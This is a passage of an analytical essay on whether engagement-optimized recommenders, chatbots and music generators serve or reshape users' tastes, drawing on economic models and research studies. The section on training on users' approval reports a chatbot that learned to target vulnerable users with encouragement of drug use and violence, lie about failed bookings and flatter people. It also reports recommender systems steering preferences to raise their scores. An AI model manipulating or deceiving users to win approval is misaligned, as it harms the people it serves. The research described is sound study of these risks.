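With v fixed, every increase in engagement leaves the person worse off. At ten items the visit is worth nothing, and if the content becomes any harder to stop consuming, the person quits altogether. When v rises with p, the move from five items to six makes the person better off, and only the later increases make them worse off. A platform that measures only session length gets the same numbers in both cases.

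This objection doesn't depend on any change of taste, so someone who accepts all of Stigler and Becker still has to answer it. It may also apply more strongly to generated media. Kleinberg and colleagues point out that a party host can't engineer each chip to maximize consumption, while a platform comes close by choosing from a huge supply of content. A generator could come even closer.

The model assumes that the reflective self is the one that counts. Joan, happily watching one more clip at midnight, might say that her earlier self set too strict a bedtime. The model also assumes that the content does not adapt as the person watches, so it can't show the effects of content that does.

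What people engage with on real feeds differs somewhat from what they say they want, but the gap varies by type of content. Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2025), in *Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media*, studied 806 Twitter users in February 2023. For each user, they collected the first ten tweets from Twitter's engagement-based ranking and the ten most recent tweets from accounts the user followed, then asked whether the user wanted to see tweets like each one. Users rated the engagement-ranked tweets slightly higher overall, by 0.06 standard deviations, but they rated the political tweets in that feed 0.18 standard deviations lower than the political tweets in the chronological feed.

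Supporters can fairly say that engagement ranking didn't fail in every respect, although a gain of 0.06 is small. They could also propose ranking by what people say they want. When Milli and colleagues tried this with the roughly 20 tweets they had for each user, the feed was less angry and happier. It was also less partisan, but almost entirely because it contained fewer tweets from the other political side. Hostility toward that side stayed about the same. Ranking by people's stated preferences can therefore still have effects that others would object to.

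Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues (2026), in *Value misalignment in X’s feed algorithm is a reflection of value tensions*, compared the stated values of 715 American users of X (formerly Twitter) with the values in the posts available to them. Posts from accounts people followed tended to match their values, with an average correlation of 0.30. The values the algorithm amplified from those posts had a correlation of −0.15 with people's own, though in a replication the correlation was slightly positive for Republicans. People's likes and reposts matched their values fairly well, but their replies did so less, perhaps because people often reply to argue. X may weight a predicted reply up to 27 times as heavily as a predicted like. If replies cause the mismatch, which the study did not test, X could reduce it by giving them less weight.

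Both studies concern posts on a platform with a lot of political content. People may have less reason to engage with songs they dislike than with posts they dislike, so the gap could be smaller for Joan's music.

### Interests that users can read and correct

If a system infers the wrong interests from users' behavior, users could inspect those inferences and correct them. *CLEAR* (Guo, Mirghaderi and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that lets people do this on Instagram and Facebook. A language model reads a user's recent activity and proposes interests in ordinary words, such as painting or reality TV. The system drops proposals that have too little support in the user's history, then displays some of the rest. Users can add or remove interests, and the system can't later undo those changes based on their behavior.

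In a review, 393 users judged about 88.5 percent of 7,261 displayed interests accurate. Among the interests that users rejected, 41 percent reflected content they had viewed without personal interest, and another 29 percent reflected temporary interests. The 41 percent is direct evidence for the objection, because the system had counted viewing as interest. But if that share applies to the reviewed interests, these mistakes made up only about 5 percent of the interests users saw. The system had already removed the guesses with the weakest support, so the figures are limited evidence of how often it would make mistakes using raw behavior alone.

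CLEAR also provides some evidence that corrections work. On the day users declared new interests, the average user received a matching video for 79.6 percent of them. The recommender would have supplied some matches anyway, but in a randomized test, CLEAR's delivery features raised a similar measure by 33.5 percentage points.

Users liked 11.55 percent of the recommended videos that matched an interest they had declared and 9.90 percent of the others. But they skipped the matching videos slightly more often and spent 10 percent less time on each. Ranking by time spent would therefore tend to push down videos that people had asked for and were more likely to say they liked. The comparison wasn't randomized, however, and some people may have declared interests they wished they had and then found the videos dull.

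Joan could use a similar list to direct her generator, and it would protect her from some bad guesses. By reading the list, she can check whether it matches her current interests, but she can't learn where they came from. If six months of string music have left her bored by jazz, the list will contain strings, and she will confirm that it is accurate. We should expect a high accuracy rating whether the system learned her tastes or shaped them. Her corrections can also go out of date. If she removes jazz in January, it stays off the list until she puts it back, and she may never hear the record that would have made her want to.

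Little of the evidence covers enough time to show whether optimized media serve people's existing tastes or change them. Bao and colleagues measured people's moods over a few minutes. Meta tested Shape Your Feed for months, but counted reactions to posts and did not examine whether people's tastes had changed. One study in Jin's review followed everyday use for 12 weeks, but its system selected existing material and aimed to reduce stress.

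To show that response-optimized media serve people over the long run, supporters would need to randomly assign some people to music generated for them and others to an ordinary music service, perhaps for a year. They would regularly ask both groups how much they enjoyed the music and whether they were glad to have spent time on it. At the end, both groups would choose from the same wide selection. A narrower range of choices among people with generated music wouldn't refute the view by itself, because Stigler and Becker's listeners may specialize too. It would be much stronger evidence against the view if people kept listening while enjoying the music less, or if they wished their tastes had not narrowed.

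## The view that the system steers tastes toward what is easy to satisfy

If a company scores its software by Joan's listening time, the software can raise its score by finding music that fits her taste better or by changing her taste to fit the music. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, drew attention to the second method in his 2019 book *Human Compatible*. *Is there evidence that recommender systems are changing*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, quotes his view that the way for a social media algorithm to get the most clicks is to "change the user's preferences so that they become more predictable", rather than just show people things they already like to click on. He thought this might favor extreme political views, because it is easier to predict what people who hold them will click.

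The system can steer tastes this way without anyone at the company intending it. Ashton and Franklin (2022), in *The problem of behaviour and preference manipulation in AI systems*, quote another passage in which Russell treats the user's mind as part of the algorithm's environment. Software trained by trial and error keeps doing whatever raises its score, whether that works by improving the music or by changing the listener.

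### A two-period example

Joan likes slow string pieces and listens to them for 5 minutes per period. The software could play her dance tracks instead. She would listen for only 3 minutes in the first period, but hearing them would shift her taste, and she would listen for 8 minutes in each period after that.

| | Period 1 | Period 2 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Serve the current taste | 5 | 5 | 10 |
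| Steer toward the new one | 3 | 8 | 11 |

The software's choice depends on its horizon, the length of time over which it counts the results. Over one period, strings yield 5 and dance music yields 3, so it plays strings. Over two periods, strings yield 10 and dance music yields 11, so it plays dance music.

The shift might not work, of course. Suppose it works with probability p, and the software goes back to strings if it fails. Steering then costs 2 minutes once and, if it works, gains 3 minutes in every later period. Over n periods it pays on average when

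3p(n − 1) > 2

With two periods, the software gains by trying to change Joan only if p is above 2/3. With 31 periods, p only has to be above about 0.022, so software that counted a month of daily listening would gain by trying even if 97 attempts in 100 failed.

We can't tell from the minutes whether Joan enjoys the dance music more or whether the shift is good for her. The example also assumes that some other taste would produce more minutes. *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems* (Carroll, Dragan and colleagues, 2022), which Russell co-wrote, gives two reasons this might be true: there may be more content for that taste, or people who feel strongly about one kind of content may engage more than people with milder preferences.

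### Hidden incentives and user tampering

A system may have an incentive to change its users but not act on it, because its training doesn't account for later results. *Hidden Incentives for Auto-Induced Distributional Shift* (Krueger, Maharaj and Leike, 2020) calls such an incentive hidden. Auto-induced distributional shift is a change that an algorithm causes in its own data. A recommender can cause this shift by changing what its users like or by driving away users who are hard to predict. For example, a music service whose jazz fans are hard to predict could become more accurate by boring them until they cancel, without changing anyone's taste.

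Krueger and colleagues tested whether a different training method could reveal a hidden incentive. In their game, a program either cooperates or defects in each round. Defecting gains half a point now but loses a full point in the next round, so a program that always defects averages −0.5 per round, while one that always cooperates averages 0. The researchers set the programs to maximize only the current round's reward, so the programs should have defected, and with ordinary training they nearly always did.

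The researchers then added population-based training, which runs many programs side by side and regularly replaces the worst 20 percent with copies of the best 20 percent. Large populations often began to cooperate. Each program still learned only from the current round, but cooperators tended to have higher scores when the method selected programs to copy. In a separate test without this selection, a standard learning method kept cooperating 80 to 90 percent of the time in three of five runs. The method credited the current choice with a benefit that came from the previous one, because a program that cooperated in one round had usually cooperated in the round before.

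In a simulated news service, population-based training made predictions more accurate, but it also made users' interests and the mix of users change faster. Krueger and colleagues had assumed that showing someone an article always increases their interest in its topic, so the simulation doesn't test whether that is true of real readers. They also tried moving the programs between environments, so that none could benefit from its own earlier choices. This largely worked in the simple tests but not in the news service.

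Kasirzadeh and Evans (2021), in *User Tampering in Reinforcement Learning Recommender Systems*, study reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and error to maximize a reward, often over many steps. They compare the actual system with the one that the same training would have produced if recommendations had no effect on later preferences. If the two would recommend different things in any situation, the actual system is exploiting what they call user tampering. The two-period system meets this definition, because if Joan's taste couldn't change, dance music would never earn more than 3 minutes and the system would play strings. The one-period system doesn't meet it, even if six months of strings happen to change what she likes.

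Their simulation shows each user 30 political articles from left-wing, centrist and right-wing sources. A strongly left-wing user starts with a 40 percent chance of clicking a left-wing article and a 10 percent chance of clicking either of the others. The simulation assumes that articles from the opposing side make partisans more loyal to their own. The algorithm spent roughly the first quarter of the articles inferring the user's politics. In the second quarter it mostly recommended articles from the opposing side, even though they got few clicks, and then it switched to the user's own side for the rest. It gave the centrist user mostly centrist articles, since it had no useful way to shift that user's preferences.

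Someone who saw only the second quarter might have praised the system for exposing people to other views. Tampering gained very little, since a simple rule that recommended at random for ten articles and then stayed with whichever source had done best earned a similar total. Even so, the algorithm settled on tampering each time the researchers retrained it. As in the news service, the researchers had built the effect on users into the simulation, though they based it on studies of social media.

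### Penalizing a shift in taste

Carroll and colleagues propose that companies estimate how a new recommender would change people's preferences before releasing it. Their method starts with records of what users saw and what they chose. It represents a person's preferences at time t as a list of numbers, u_t, and an item as another list, x_t. The item's value to the person is the dot product u_t · x_t, and the researchers assume a formula that turns these values into the probability of each choice.

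Nobody can observe u_t directly, so the researchers train a neural network to estimate it from the person's history, and they judge each estimate by how well it predicts the next choice. To forecast a new recommender's effect, they let it propose items to the simulated person. They then draw a choice, add it to the history and estimate the preferences again. Repeating this process forecasts the person's taste many steps ahead.

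The next problem is to decide which shifts are worrying. Carroll and colleagues don't try to define bad shifts. They name a few "safe shifts" and flag anything far from them. One safe baseline is the set of preferences the person started with. Another is the path those preferences would take if a recommender chose items at random, which the researchers call natural preference shifts. The distance from a baseline is

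D = Σ E[x_t · u_t − x_t · u_t^safe]

where E means the expected value, x_t is the item the person chose under the new system, u_t is the person's preferences under that system, and u_t^safe is the baseline preferences. In the two-period example, the dance tracks earn 3 + 8 minutes from the Joan who was steered. They would have earned 3 + 3 from a Joan whose taste had stayed the same, so the distance is 5.

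To discourage steering, the researchers change the score that the recommender maximizes. They add the value of the chosen items according to the person's initial preferences, u_0, and according to the preferences a random recommender would have produced, u_t^rand:

score = Σ E[x_t · u_t + ν₁(x_t · u_0) + ν₂(x_t · u_t^rand)]

The weights ν₁ and ν₂ set how much the baselines count. If both are 1 and Joan's baseline taste stays the same, strings score 10 + 10 + 10 = 30 and steering scores 11 + 6 + 6 = 23, so the two-period system now plays strings. If she would have come to like dance music anyway, the last 6 in steering's score would be 11, so steering would lose less.

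Carroll and colleagues tested this on simulated users whose choices were easier to predict under certain preferences. The users also moved toward preferences that they expected the recommender to satisfy. The table gives the average total value of the users' choices, judged by three sets of preferences.

| Recommender | Preferences it produced | Initial preferences | Random-recommender preferences |
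|---|---|---|---|
| Short horizon | 5.71 | 1.99 | 2.01 |
| Long horizon | 7.49 | −0.08 | −1.09 |
| Long horizon with penalty | 5.28 | 6.21 | 4.57 |

The long-horizon recommender produced the most engagement, but its items had slightly negative value when judged by users' initial preferences. With the penalty, users chose items they would have valued from the start. Engagement fell by about 30 percent. Carroll and colleagues describe this loss as slight, but few companies would accept it voluntarily.

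Those figures come from tests in which the researchers used the true rules for how preferences changed. The penalty also worked when they trained recommenders with a model learned from simulated histories, which is closer to what a company could do. The learned model ranked the recommenders correctly, but it gave the worst one a combined score of 7.17 when the true score was 3.36, so a company relying on it would have noticed the problem but underestimated it.

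The choice of baseline is harder to defend for music. Most people have never found songs by drawing them at random, so a taste formed that way would hardly be natural. It isn't even clear what a random song would be for a generator. The penalty would also count against a lucky discovery that changed Joan's taste for the better. *Constructive Alignment* (2026) proposes a looser approach, capping both the total shift away from a baseline and the shift in any single step, but someone still has to choose the baseline and the caps.

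### Training on users' approval

Chatbots provide a more recent test, because companies can train them directly on users' reactions. Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small language model, on approval from users simulated by other language models. In one task, some users wanted encouragement to take drugs or commit violence, and the model learned to give it. When only 2 percent of users would reward this, the model learned to recognize them from hints about their character. It encouraged them and gave everyone else ordinary advice. Standard tests for flattery and toxic language detected no difference from the original model.

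In most of these cases, the conversation lasted a single turn, so the model was exploiting a weakness the user already had, not steering in the two-period sense. In another task that comes closer to steering, users were unsure whether to try something harmful, such as smoking, and those who tried it had a good experience and rated the rest of the conversation more highly. The model learned to leave out the drawbacks. But this task used a horizon of two turns, and when the researchers extended it to as many as ten, training became unstable and the harmful behavior did not increase significantly.

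The attempted fixes only partly worked. In a booking task, the original training taught the model to lie about failed bookings. When the researchers used a second model to remove harmful conversations from the training data, the lying stopped, but the model learned to talk people out of booking instead.

OpenAI encountered a related problem with real users less than six months later. *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes an update to ChatGPT on April 25, 2025, which added users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings to the training reward. The new version flattered people and went as far as "validating doubts, fueling anger, urging impulsive actions". OpenAI's early assessment was that several changes together had weakened the main reward, which had kept flattery in check. Users who tried the update before release seemed to like it, and OpenAI launched it even though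 some expert testers felt something was off. OpenAI began withdrawing the update three days later.

OpenAI's first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, attributed the sycophancy to too much attention to short-term feedback and promised to give more weight to long-term satisfaction. That should help with flattery that people soon regret. But a longer horizon also made steering the better strategy in the two-period example. If the chatbot has changed what satisfies a person, asking that person again in six months won't reveal the problem.

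Meta has since published a detailed account of training chatbots for engagement. *CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026) describes 15 versions of the model behind the AI characters on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. After the public launch, seven of eight new versions raised engagement in week-long randomized tests, and one raised a measure of engagement depth by 19.4 percent. Meta decided against training the model directly to maximize predicted approval, and used the predictions only to help select training examples. The predictions rewarded flattery because users often gave a thumbs-up at the end of a conversation, when the chatbot was thanking them or wishing them good night.

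Even so, depth of engagement fell by 2.9 percent with version 12, although the model Meta used to predict people's preferences had favored that version over its predecessor 70.7 percent of the time on conversations from users. Steering tastes is harder in practice than in theory, because a system that can't reliably predict short-term engagement will struggle to plan a change in taste.

### Do short horizons prevent steering?

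Many deployed systems optimize for only the next few minutes. *Save, Revisit, Retain* (2025) reports that many existing methods prioritize immediate engagement, such as clicks and saves. According to *Who's in Charge?* (2026), most of the human preference data used to train chatbots capture only what people want in the short term. A one-period system plays Joan her strings, so a skeptic can accept Russell's argument and still deny that it describes the software people use.

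This is a good objection to the claim that today's systems pursue a strategy, but those systems may still change tastes by accident. Joan's software turned a slight preference for strings into boredom with jazz by playing what she liked best at the time. In Carroll and colleagues' simulation, the short-horizon recommender also left users with choices that scored poorly when judged by their initial preferences, at 1.99 compared with 6.21 for the penalized system.

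Accidental changes in taste should usually go in a different direction from steering. A short-horizon system tends to strengthen the taste a user already has, while a steering system moves users toward whichever taste earns the most. Researchers could test for steering by giving people with different tastes two versions of a service that differ only in how far ahead they optimize. If only the long-horizon version moved both jazz fans and fans of string music toward dance music, that would be good evidence of steering. Direction doesn't always distinguish the two, however, because in Carroll and colleagues' simulation the short-horizon system pushed users the same way as the long-horizon one, only less far.

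Companies are also optimizing their systems over longer periods, because they want people to come back. *Save, Revisit, Retain* describes a search system for a platform with hundreds of millions of users. To increase long-term retention, the system favors items people are likely to save and return to. Even if such a system never represents a person's taste, it can favor items that bring people back by changing what they want.

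A company's own tests can also reward a system for its longer-term effects on users. Suppose Meta gives some users a new chatbot for a week and keeps it if they talk to it more. A version that changes people's habits on Monday then gets credit for the extra conversation on Sunday, even if its training considered only the next reply. Population-based training revealed the hidden incentive in Krueger and colleagues' game in the same way. There is no evidence that this has happened at Meta, and a week is a short time to change anyone's taste.

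### How far the evidence reaches

The arithmetic shows only that steering gives a higher score if another taste would score higher and the system can bring it about within its horizon without losing more than it gains. Kasirzadeh and Evans reach a similar result using causal diagrams. They find that an incentive to tamper with users' interests can arise whenever recommendations affect those interests, the interests affect later clicks, and the system gains from those clicks. They add that a system with this incentive may never learn to act on it.

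The simulations go further, because ordinary learning methods found the strategy without anyone programming it in, though the researchers had built worlds where it was available. Carroll and colleagues say they chose a setting in which the system would act on its incentive. Some accounts for the public omit this qualification. CITRIS, a University of California research institute, says in a summary that the study revealed that certain recommender systems "try to manipulate user preferences", although every user in the study was simulated.

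OpenAI and Meta observed with real people that training on approval or engagement changes what a system produces, and that people respond. Neither company reported whether anyone's preferences shifted afterward. Field studies of recommender systems, covered in a later section, are better evidence on that point.

### What a generator adds

A company that can only choose from a catalogue has to steer Joan with existing recordings. There may be nothing halfway between her string pieces and the dance tracks, so the company loses 2 minutes of listening in the first period, and she may notice the change. A generator can put a faint beat under the strings and make it a little louder each day. If Joan listened to such a blend for 4 minutes instead of 3, and it shifted her taste equally well, the chance of success needed to make up the loss over two periods would fall from 2/3 to 1/3.

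A generator can also run better experiments by changing one feature of a song, measuring Joan's response, and learning which changes she accepts. Advertisers already do something similar with short texts, although they aim for an immediate response rather than a change of taste. *Offline-to-Online Creative Optimization with Generative Models and Adaptive Testing* (2026) simulated adaptive testing of generated messages, in which the software showed the more successful ones more often. With 30 candidates and enough trials, this method did better than the best human-written message. Without adaptive testing, results stayed close to the average for human-written messages.

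The gains in real products have been smaller, and the personalization cruder. *HLLM-Creator* (2025) describes a system that writes advertisement titles for Douyin, the Chinese version of TikTok. Writing a title when someone searched was too slow, so the system divided users into 256 groups and wrote titles for each group in advance. This raised three advertising measures by 0.3 to 0.5 percent. Meta's chatbots are closer to Joan's software, because the model can make a picture during a conversation without being asked. The version that introduced this feature scored 2.1 percent higher on a measure of how widely people engaged, but it also included other improvements.

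Generation also weakens one of the reasons for steering. A service with 10,000 dance tracks and 40 string pieces gains if Joan comes to like dance music, because it will soon run out of string pieces to play her. A generator can keep making string pieces, so it doesn't have this reason to change her taste. It still gains by steering her toward tastes that are easier to predict or that keep her listening longer.

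Steering would be harder to detect, however. Researchers can examine a catalogue recommender by giving different accounts the same items and comparing the recommendations. In Scientific American's *AI Will Turn Our Lives into The Truman Show*, Carl Bergstrom and Brandon Ogbunu imagine a football fan who gets articles and podcasts that software has written only for that fan. They worry mainly that people would no longer share an understanding of the world. In Joan's case, nobody else would have heard the song with the faint beat, or the slightly louder one the next day, so a friend couldn't tell her that her music had been changing.

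## The view that accurate prediction stops tastes from developing

Joan's software could leave her worse off even if it predicts her reactions correctly and isn't designed to change her. Suppose she has never heard gamelan, the Indonesian music of gongs and metal xylophones, and would dislike it at first but love it by the fourth hearing. Every day the software correctly predicts that she would dislike it, so it never plays her any, and she never hears it enough to love it.

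Samsun Knight, who studies marketing at the University of Toronto, published a mathematical model of this problem in 2026 and summarizes it in *Why Spotify Might Work Better If It Were Worse at Its Job*. His main example is hip-hop, which began at parties in the Bronx in the 1970s and took decades to become the top-selling music in America. He imagines an algorithm controlling all music discovery in 1978. It recommends hip-hop to people used to disco and funk, gets little engagement, and stops promoting it before they have heard enough to appreciate it.

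The example is less persuasive for software that ranks songs separately for each listener. A radio station has to choose one playlist for everybody, but a personalized recommender would have kept playing hip-hop to the people in the Bronx who liked it early on. Hip-hop would probably have survived, but the disco fans who needed another year to like it would have lost out.

### Six hearings of a new style

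Suppose Joan's enjoyment of gamelan changes as follows, while strings always give her 5.

| Hearing | Enjoyment of gamelan | Average so far | Enjoyment of strings |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 2.00 | 5 |
| 2 | 4 | 3.00 | 5 |
| 3 | 6 | 4.00 | 5 |
| 4 | 8 | 5.00 | 5 |
| 5 | 7 | 5.40 | 5 |
| 6 | 5 | 5.33 | 5 |

Gamelan fails a two-hearing test with an average of 3 but passes a six-hearing test with an average of 5.33. After four hearings the two styles have the same average, even though Joan has preferred gamelan since the third.

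The software can also keep playing gamelan for too long. If it played more because the average was 5.33, and the next two hearings gave her 3 and 1, the average would fall to 4.5. She would have been better off going back to strings for a while.

In Knight's model, too, enjoyment of a style rises with familiarity and then falls. A curator, which can be a person or a program, chooses what the listener hears and observes only her engagement. In simplified form,

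engagement = q + g(k)

where q is how good the style is for her and g(k) is the effect of having heard it k times before. Suppose q is 6 for gamelan, but unfamiliarity takes off 4 at the first hearing and 2 at the second. For strings, q is only 4, and long familiarity adds 1. The curator observes an average of 3 for gamelan and 5 for strings, so it puts the worse style first.

### Short horizons and self-confirming predictions

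Even a curator that has the whole curve can make this mistake if it counts only the next two hearings. It then compares a total of 6 for gamelan with 10 for strings and plays strings. Knight calls this myopia and argues that it is common because platforms usually test changes for weeks or months, while a taste for a genre develops over years. Joan could hear six gamelan pieces in an afternoon, so the example fits his argument only if each "hearing" stands for a longer period of contact with the style.

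Myopia does less harm when listeners only need a rest from their favorites. *Rebounding Bandits for Modeling Satiation Effects* (Leqi, Kılınç-Karzan and colleagues, 2020) models options that become less rewarding with each consecutive use and recover when left alone. If all the options decline and recover in the same predictable way, the optimal policy is to always choose the one that is most rewarding at the moment. As Joan tires of strings, for example, jazz becomes the better choice. But leaving gamelan unplayed doesn't make her like it more, because she has to hear it before she can like it.

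A longer horizon would help Joan develop a taste for gamelan, but it also made steering worthwhile in the earlier two-period example. Both involve accepting less now to get more later, so a company can't give its software an incentive to develop Joan's taste without also giving it an incentive to steer her.

Software may also treat tastes as fixed when its own choices are changing them, a mistake Knight calls causal misspecification. After measuring gamelan at 3, the software records 3 as its quality and stops playing it, so it collects no evidence that the rating is wrong. If Joan's familiarity fades, a single retest a year later gives 2 again and seems to confirm the rating.

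Something similar can happen to a favorite. Suppose Joan would get 7 from strings after a month without them, but only 5 when she hears them every day. The software plays them every day, predicts 5, and observes 5. Knight calls this a self-confirming equilibrium, in which the predictions can be extremely accurate as long as the curator keeps behaving the same way. An engineer who compared the predictions with the data would find no error.

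*Recommendation algorithms might be making your entertainment boring, new research suggests* (Dolan, 2026) describes a version of this that Knight calls straddling. The curator overplays a good item until the listener is sick of it, switches to a bad one just long enough to confirm that it is bad, and then returns to the good one. It never learns that the listener needed a break from the good item. In the model, a curator that treats tastes as fixed eventually stops exploring.

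Knight gives "Marvel fatigue" as a real-world example, pointing out that 2025 was the first year since 2011 in which no superhero film took more than $700 million worldwide. That is consistent with the model, but a run of bad films could also explain it.

### Why some error can help

If accurate predictions keep Joan from hearing gamelan, less accurate ones might expose her to it. Knight finds that moderate prediction error raises listeners' welfare in the long run, because it gives them a break from overplayed favorites and lets them hear unfamiliar styles often enough to appreciate them. Too much error lowers welfare again, because the curator loses the information it needs to choose well. According to Dolan, the benefit was clearer when the model had three or more items, since a perfectly accurate curator never gave a good new item enough exposure.

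The kind of error matters too. Suppose the software replaces one song in ten with a random choice from 20 unfamiliar styles, all of which would affect Joan as gamelan does. Over 200 songs she hears 20 of these, or one per style on average. She hears only about a quarter of the styles a second time, and fewer than one in fifty a fourth time. She gets about 40 fewer points of enjoyment than she would from hearing only strings, and develops almost no new tastes.

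Now suppose the software overrates gamelan and plays it six times. Joan loses 4 points over the first two hearings but is 2 points ahead by the sixth, so a mistake has to persist to be useful. Knight's own examples, a DJ with eclectic taste and a friend who insists on a particular film, are closer to persistent mistakes than to random noise. A company could do the same deliberately by picking a few unfamiliar styles and staying with each for a while.

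### How the model differs from Becker and Murphy's

Knight builds on an older economic theory of how experience changes enjoyment. Becker and Murphy (1988), in *A Theory of Rational Addiction*, developed Stigler and Becker's account of music into a general theory of habits. A person's consumption capital, S, grows with current consumption, c, and wears off at a rate δ. In its simplest form,

change in S = c − δS

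The person's utility depends on c, S and other goods. A habit is beneficial if more capital raises utility or earnings, and harmful if it lowers them. Their examples of beneficial habits include jogging and religion.

Knight says the standard model assumes that more familiarity is always better, but the model assumes this only for beneficial habits. In his version, listening to one style of music can start as a beneficial habit and become a harmful one as familiarity builds up.

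A bigger difference is that in Knight's model the curator chooses for Joan. Becker and Murphy's consumers, like Stigler and Becker's, choose for themselves and look ahead. If Joan were like them, she would sit through two unpleasant gamelan pieces because she knew she would enjoy later ones, but the curator may not look that far ahead.

Real listeners may not look that far ahead either. Becker and Murphy's theory implies that people who care less about the future take up fewer beneficial habits, so an impatient Joan with a shelf of gamelan records might also give up after two. To blame the software, one has to show that without it she would have been more patient or had a more patient friend.

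Becker and Murphy also find that strongly habit-forming goods can have a tipping point. A person whose capital is below it gradually gives up the good, while one whose capital is above it consumes more and more until consumption levels off. If music works like this, two extra hearings at the right time could decide whether Joan acquires a taste for gamelan or forgets about it.

### Aesthetic autonomy

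Joan might reply that she is happy with strings. The philosopher Anthony Cross, writing in the *Journal of Aesthetics and Art Criticism*, argues that people who rely too heavily on recommendations explore less, are less satisfied, and lose some of their aesthetic autonomy, which is roughly their control over what they come to value in art. Cross thinks the most popular systems are built to captivate their users. They offer content and ways of engaging with it that are attractive at first and effortless, and they eventually reshape people's tastes in ways that tie them to the platform.

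This gives Joan something to worry about even if her tastes broaden. Imagine two Joans who love the same ten styles. One found them by reading, borrowing records and giving up on some of them. The other got them from software that introduced a new style every spring. If they enjoy their music equally, they score the same on Knight's measure of welfare. But if the software shuts down, the second Joan may have no idea how to find an eleventh style, which seems to be the kind of loss that concerns Cross.

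However, Arielli (2018), in *Taste and the algorithm*, notes that people have long relied on critics and other tastemakers to choose art, and that platforms can help people understand and refine their tastes. He distinguishes systems that help people find what they want from systems that keep them looking. If Joan takes a critic's advice, she can read the critic's reasons and learn to listen for the same things. She learns much less from software that only plays the next song, but a company could add explanations. Cross also considers whether people could use recommender systems in better ways.

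### Whether platforms can explore

Dolan reports that Knight proved his results mathematically and checked them with 1,000 simulated trials. No listeners took part in the study. The results show what would happen if familiarity and curators worked as Knight assumes, but not how often this happens to Spotify users.

Some evidence supports the assumption that first reactions favor the familiar. In the experiment in *Algorithms vs. Peers* (2025), users in every group were more likely to click on articles that were redundant and less diverse. But people click before they read, so their clicks can't show whether they would have come to like the unfamiliar articles.

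Google has found that ordinary tests undervalue exploration, though for a different reason from Knight's. *Long-Term Value of Exploration* (Su, Wang and colleagues, 2023) describes an experiment that reserved places in a very large short-video service for new and little-watched videos. Such experiments often show no gain or even a loss in engagement, partly because both groups of users draw on the same videos, so anything one group discovers also benefits the other. The researchers therefore gave each group its own share of the videos. Over three months, exploration increased the number of videos that reached 10,000 positive reactions by about 50 percent, and the number that reached 10 million by about the same proportion. The researchers also report that having more of these successful videos raised long-term engagement.

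This gives a platform a commercial reason to explore even if nobody's taste grows. When a user tries an unknown video and likes it, the company can show it to millions of others. The reason is weaker for Joan's generator. Nobody else will hear her gamelan piece, so the company only learns something about what people like her enjoy.

Exploration can sometimes bring immediate benefits. Li and Tuzhilin (2026), in *When Does a Recommendation Spark Curiosity?*, built a recommender that estimates how curious a person will be about each item. Estimated curiosity rises and then falls as items get further from what the person knows. The distance that produces the most curiosity differs for each item, because people have to know something related before they notice what they are missing. In a large experiment on an Asian video platform, the recommender raised clicks, views and time spent compared with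 the existing system, and the company adopted it.

So a company that cares only about engagement may still find it profitable to show people unfamiliar things. But Li and Tuzhilin's system favors items just beyond what a person already knows. Joan knows nothing close to gamelan, so the system might never suggest it. The gains were also larger for people with long viewing histories.

People with short histories may also tolerate less novelty. Ayiku, Emebo and Osei (2026), in *Modeling User Exploration Saturation*, examined existing records of film ratings and music listening. More varied recommendations often failed to improve results or made them worse, and this happened sooner for people with short histories. One measure checked whether the recommendations included the item a person chose next. It has the same weakness as a two-hearing test, because it counts recommending gamelan to Joan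 as a failure until she has learned to look for it.

### Introducing a style gradually

A platform could also make the first hearings of unfamiliar music easier. *Feedback-Driven Gradual Discovery for Expanding Musical Preferences* (Nonnemaker, Isufaj and colleagues, 2025) asked people to choose an unfamiliar genre they wanted to explore. Each participant then received six sets of 20 recommended songs over a period of up to two weeks. One group got songs from the new genre from the start. Two others started with songs close to their existing tastes and moved toward the genre in steps. In one of those two groups, the steps depended on feedback.

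By the end, people in the gradual groups rated their affinity for the genre at 4.87 on a seven-point scale, compared with 1.94 for the abrupt group. They also liked 34 percent of the songs they received from the genre, while the abrupt group liked 12 percent. Responding to feedback seemed to help a little more, but the difference wasn't statistically significant.

Only 21 people finished the study, six of them in the abrupt group, and some participants worked for a music video platform. The researchers didn't follow them afterward, so the new tastes may not have lasted. Even so, the abrupt group's results count against the hearing example. Their affinity for the genre started out higher than the other groups' and then quickly fell, although they heard far more of it. If that result holds up with more people, simply repeating a difficult style to win a listener over could put her off it.

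A generator should be good at gradual introductions, since it could blend gamelan tuning into Joan's strings as easily as a dance beat. If blending raised her enjoyment of the first two hearings from 2 and 4 to 4 and 5, and taught her as much, the initial loss would fall from 4 points to 1, and gamelan would come out ahead after four hearings instead of five. However, nobody has shown that getting used to a blend prepares people for the unblended music. Nonnemaker and colleagues also warn that a platform that chose the genre itself could use their method to promote sponsored music.

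Blending may also keep Joan from knowing what she is enjoying. *How do you know you won't like it if you've (never) tried* (2026) models people who discover their preferences by consuming goods in bundles. When a bundle turns out better or worse than expected, they have to work out which part was responsible, and a provider can speed up or slow down this learning by choosing which bundles to offer. If Joan only hears gamelan tuning with strings, she can't tell which she likes. If the company wanted her to learn, its generator could teach her more by changing one element at a time.

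### Endless variations on a known taste

Joan would eventually run out of string pieces, and that would push her toward another style. A generator can always make her more, so she could go on for years without that push.

How much this matters depends on what she gets tired of. If she tires of particular songs, new ones will keep her interested and remove a reason to explore. If she tires of the whole style, as in Knight's model, new string pieces will bore her too. She might even leave sooner than she would have with a catalogue, because the software would never have to play anything but strings.

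A generator could also improve the string music. Suppose it varies the pieces so skillfully that Joan's enjoyment rises from 5 to 6 and stays there. Gamelan, which averages 5.33, now fails the six-hearing test as well. On these numbers the software is right to reject it, because six string pieces give her 36 points and six gamelan pieces only 32. But if alternating the two would have given her 7 once she had learned to like gamelan, she would have gained from the early hearings in the long run. The more the generator improves the music she already likes, the more enjoyment she has to give up to find out whether she could come to like something else.

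## What musical pleasure depends on in the brain

Suppose Joan's software could measure her pleasure perfectly. It could find the sounds that please her most and keep making them, but this would work only if those sounds kept having the same effect on her. If the effect depends on what she has already heard, every song the software plays also changes what will please her next.

### Chills and dopamine

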